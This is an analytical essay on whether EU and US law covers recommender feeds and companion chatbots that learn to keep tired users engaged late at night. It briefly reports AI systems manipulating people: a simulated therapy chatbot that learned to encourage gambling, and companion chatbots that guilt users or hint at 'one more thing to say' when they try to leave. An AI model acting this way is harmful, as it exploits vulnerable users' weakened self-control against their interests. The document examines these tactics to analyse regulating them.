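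### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, how their design could harm users' well-being. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. The act neither defines nor bans addictive design, so the Commission's cases depend on whether a company examined and reduced the risk properly. The Commission doesn't have to show that anyone meant to cause harm.

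On February 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the EU's Digital Services Act. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also said a constant supply of new videos can put people on "autopilot" and reduce their self-control. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, adapt its recommender system and introduce effective breaks, "including during the night".

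In *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, Daher (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson called TikTok "by far" the most used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU. This shows how popular TikTok is at night, but not whether its feed serves different videos then. TikTok called the addictive design findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means.

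The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook on July 10. It said Meta had disregarded available information about minors' use at night and about how optimising reels and stories could lead to compulsive use (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". The last change is the most relevant to learned exploitation because it concerns what the system learns from as well as how long people can scroll.

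On November 6, the Commission criticised TikTok's feed for drawing people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos on topics such as sadness or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the feed treats repeated watching as a sign of interest and recommends more of the same. A feed could also treat watching as a sign of interest when someone is just too tired to stop. TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

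After the Commission issues preliminary findings, the company can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before making a final decision. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. By March, the Commission had not published its full findings from the February case, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), so outsiders could not check its evidence on night use.

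A feed that learned to target tired users would probably fall under the act if it posed a serious enough risk to well-being. A platform could respond by adding night-time breaks, which would reduce the harm whether the feed exploited users equally at all hours or targeted particular times. But the feed could keep what it had learned about late hours and still put the most tempting videos at the top at 1 a.m.

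TikTok's risk report shows how little an assessment can reveal. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the company gave all "Online Engagement Risks" a single set of ratings, with harm rated as likely before its safety measures and the remaining risk as medium. One measure breaks up runs of similar videos, but TikTok doesn't state in the report how much repetition it tolerates. As evidence, the company cites removals of videos that broke its rules, although the measure applies to videos that don't break them. Isola adds that TikTok measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, not by their effect.

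The act also requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. Such a feed couldn't adapt to one person's late-night habits, but it could probably still adapt to the time of day by showing everyone the videos that keep the average viewer watching longest at 1 a.m.

### The AI Act's bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. One of its bans concerns manipulation. To apply it, a regulator must show that:

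1. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
4. this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Under the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines, the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can cover a system that picks up such techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if nobody intended it. The simulated therapy chatbot that learned to encourage susceptible users' gambling is an example of such learning.

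The ban applies more easily to a companion chatbot that makes someone feel guilty for going to bed than to a video feed. Each video in a feed may be harmless, and viewers know that they are watching videos, so a regulator would have to argue that selecting and timing ordinary videos is itself a manipulative technique.

Another ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Tiredness doesn't fit the list well, because it is temporary and happens to everyone. The guidelines do count some temporary situations, such as unemployment. They exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it and it isn't specific to a social or economic situation, although exploiting a lonely person might still fall under the ban on manipulation. Ordinary tiredness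 would presumably be treated the same way.

The ban might cover some tired people for reasons other than tiredness. It protects a 14-year-old because of age, and severe chronic insomnia might count as a disability. A regulator would still have to connect the exploitation to the person's age or disability, which could be difficult if the feed responds to slow scrolling in the same way for a teenager, an insomniac and a healthy adult who stayed up late.

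The blog Transformative Private Law counts 25 mentions of vulnerability in the AI Act and points out that deciding whom to protect is a political choice. Adding tiredness to the Act's list of vulnerabilities would protect more people, but it could also extend a ban meant for serious abuses to ordinary late-night advertising and entertainment.

The requirement of significant harm limits both bans further. The act's preamble includes harm that builds up over time. Losing 20 minutes of sleep a night adds up to about 120 hours a year, but a regulator would need evidence that this loss seriously affected someone's health or finances. Harm would be easier to prove if a chatbot kept someone awake for several nights during a mental health crisis.

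### Unfair practices and the average consumer

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers most dealings between companies and consumers. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer. The average consumer here means someone who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious, a standard most people don't meet at 2 a.m.

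In a 2024 case about an Italian bank that sold insurance alongside loans, the EU's top court accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. A regulator could therefore argue that the average user of a late-night feed is tired, but it is unclear whether a court would agree. The directive also protects groups who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, but like the AI Act's list, this one does not fit tired adults well.

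*Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, by Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), proposes a broader idea of digital vulnerability, in which anyone can become vulnerable to a system that tracks their behavior and adapts to it. This idea fits well with a user who may be able to resist a feed in the afternoon but not when tired.

*Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that the directive already bans designs that use data analysis and people's behavioural traits to keep them on a service longer. Such designs would count either as undue influence or as a breach of the general test. On this reading, the ban could cover a feed that exploits tiredness. But one of the directive's tests for undue influence is whether the trader exploited a serious circumstance "of which the trader is aware", so a company could reply that it didn't know its system had learned to exploit tiredness.

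### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". This would make consumer law easier to apply when someone loses two hours of sleep but spends no money.

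The proposal would also extend the list of vulnerabilities to personal circumstances, but only those "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). A parent who has been awake for two nights with a sick child might meet this test, but someone who is just sleepy at midnight probably would not. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), includes exhaustion among the passing conditions that can change how people respond to commercial pressure.

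A regulator might not need to show that users were vulnerable. Article 10 of the proposal would ban interfaces likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour, and would apply to every company with an online interface. A separate blacklist includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Depending on the final wording, that entry might cover a companion app that keeps pressing users to stay after they say goodbye.

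The proposal treats addictive features more leniently. It covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI, but mainly requires companies to let users switch them off. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) quotes Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, as promising "more choice and control for consumers".

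Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves users with too much work. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it could disrupt businesses and the consumer experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to require users to opt in.

An off switch would do little for a person who is already scrolling at 12:30 a.m. and has to find the right menu. It also might not change the ranking, so with autoplay off, a feed could still put the most tempting video next, one tap away.

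The proposal also leaves a gap in advertising. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a broad ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposed rule covers only minors and sensitive personal data. The proposal does restrict harmful personalised pricing when a company knows with reasonable certainty that a customer is vulnerable. But it doesn't require companies to collect more data to find out, so a seller could avoid the restriction by not checking whether its customers are exhausted.

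The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the proposal, and its rules would apply a year after it becomes law. Breaches that affect consumers across much of the EU could lead to fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

### Unfairness and deception in the United States

Under the US Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. US consumer law has no test based on a list of vulnerable groups, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that the company intended harm.

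The FTC can treat a small harm to many people as substantial. If an app kept 10 million people awake six minutes longer one night, they would lose a million hours of sleep in total. But the FTC usually relies on financial losses or clear risks to health and safety, so it would have to persuade a court that this lost sleep was an injury too. The company would argue that users could avoid the injury by closing the app. The FTC might reply that people can't reasonably guard against a weakness that a hidden system has learned to exploit, but this argument would be more convincing with evidence that users had tried to stop using the app.

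The ban on deception could apply if a company misled users about its product. Suppose a platform advertised a night mode that "helps you switch off" after its own tests had found that people using it watched longer. The FTC could challenge the claim without having to decide whether the feed was manipulative. A platform that made no promises about sleep would be harder to challenge for deception, although leaving out important facts can be deceptive too.

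### Rules for companion chatbots

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires a break reminder for minors at least every three hours, so a teenager who chats from 11 p.m. to 1:30 a.m. could get no reminder. The law doesn't require break reminders for adults.

An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging greater engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the law, so the final version doesn't directly cover an app that learns to prolong conversations with tired users, unless the app also violates another requirement, such as having a procedure for conversations about suicide.

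Since November 2025, New York has required operators to tell users every three hours that they aren't communicating with a human. The rule covers adults too, but it doesn't require operators to suggest a break, and a user who knows the chatbot is software may still find it hard to leave.

A 2026 Washington State law addresses the chatbot's behaviour more directly. From January 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques to keep minors engaged. Those techniques include expressing loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, and discouraging breaks. A regulator could look for such replies in transcripts, without having to show that the user was tired or why the chatbot had learned the tactic. But the law protects only users under 18, and it might be harder to apply to the most effective tactic in the goodbye experiment, which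 was hinting that there is one more thing to say.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025, and the government finalised them in 2026. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also barred providers from making emotional dependence a design goal and from obstructing users who wanted to leave an emotional companionship service. The rule on leaving would protect a tired adult at any hour, but the one on design goals would be less useful if dependence arose as a side effect of training the AI to increase return visits.

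The Chinese draft also asked providers to identify users' emotional states and signs of dependence so that the providers could intervene. This might help someone who writes at 3 a.m. that they can't stop chatting. But a provider could also use these signals for profit, as a gambling operator could with its predictions.

### Proving harm that nobody designed

An investigator probably won't find an explicit instruction to exploit tired users, because the pattern is spread across millions of learned parameters. Laws that cover effects as well as intentions avoid part of this problem, but someone still has to show what would have happened with a different system.

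Suppose 100 people stay on an app past the bedtime they set themselves, and 80 of them would have done so even if the feed had not learned to target tired users. Targeting kept the other 20 up, but nobody can tell which 20 they are. If one of the 100 sues, they can show only a 20 percent chance that targeting kept them up, while civil courts in the United States usually require more than 50 percent. A regulator with data on the whole group could show that targeting kept about 20 people up, but it would need to compare the feed with a version that does not target tired users, and usually only the platform can run that comparison.

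Rules that depend on what a company knows make the problem worse, because they give the company a reason not to investigate. A firm that tests its feed and finds that users' regret rises at night has created evidence against itself, while a competitor that skips the test can truthfully say it knew of no problem. The Digital Services Act weakens this incentive, since the European Commission can fault a large platform for failing to examine the risk.

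Responsibility can be harder to assign when a companion app uses another company's language model. Pressure to keep chatting might come from the original model, the app's instructions to the model, or a program that selects the most engaging reply. An investigator could send the same bedtime goodbyes to the original model and to the finished app. If only the app pressed users to stay, the evidence would point mainly to its operator.

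### Whether companies should have to test

The Digital Services Act lists testing and adapting recommender systems as a possible safety measure, but it doesn't prescribe a test for weak self-control. EDRi (2026) uses the term "Behavioural Design Impact Assessments" in its position paper on digital fairness. Such an assessment could include the randomized trial described earlier.

The best argument for such a duty is that large platforms already have the users, the data and the means to run trials. By the higher of the earlier estimates, a basic trial would need just under 4,000 people, a tiny share of a large platform's users. The company would have to pay for surveys and might lose some engagement in the comparison group.

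A small companion app with 20,000 users would have to enrol a fifth of them in the same trial. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) argues that new consumer rules need to balance protection with competitiveness. A uniform duty could favour large companies that can spread its cost. Small apps could instead run the goodbye test, which needs no human participants.

Testing could also intrude on users' privacy, because the best test of tiredness would use sleep records, which are more sensitive than most viewing data. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) raises the related objection that new EU rules on vulnerability would be redundant and would harm privacy. Companies could limit the intrusion by asking volunteers for sleep data, storing it separately and deleting it after the trial. They would not need to predict how tired every user is each night.

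In the United States, a duty to test might also violate the right to free speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld a block on a California rule that required companies to report how their services could expose children to harmful material. The court found that the rule probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial questions. A duty to measure how long people stay after saying goodbye would require less judgement about content. But a rule requiring platforms to rank some videos lower at night would affect their editorial choices more directly, so it would probably face stronger objections.

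The weak evidence of harm is a good reason not to ban every feed that adapts to the time of day. Testing these feeds is easier to justify, because a trial could supply the missing evidence and might clear a platform of suspicion. A company could choose a test it is likely to pass, for instance by surveying only users who were happy enough to reply. To prevent this, the regulator could approve the trial's design before it begins.
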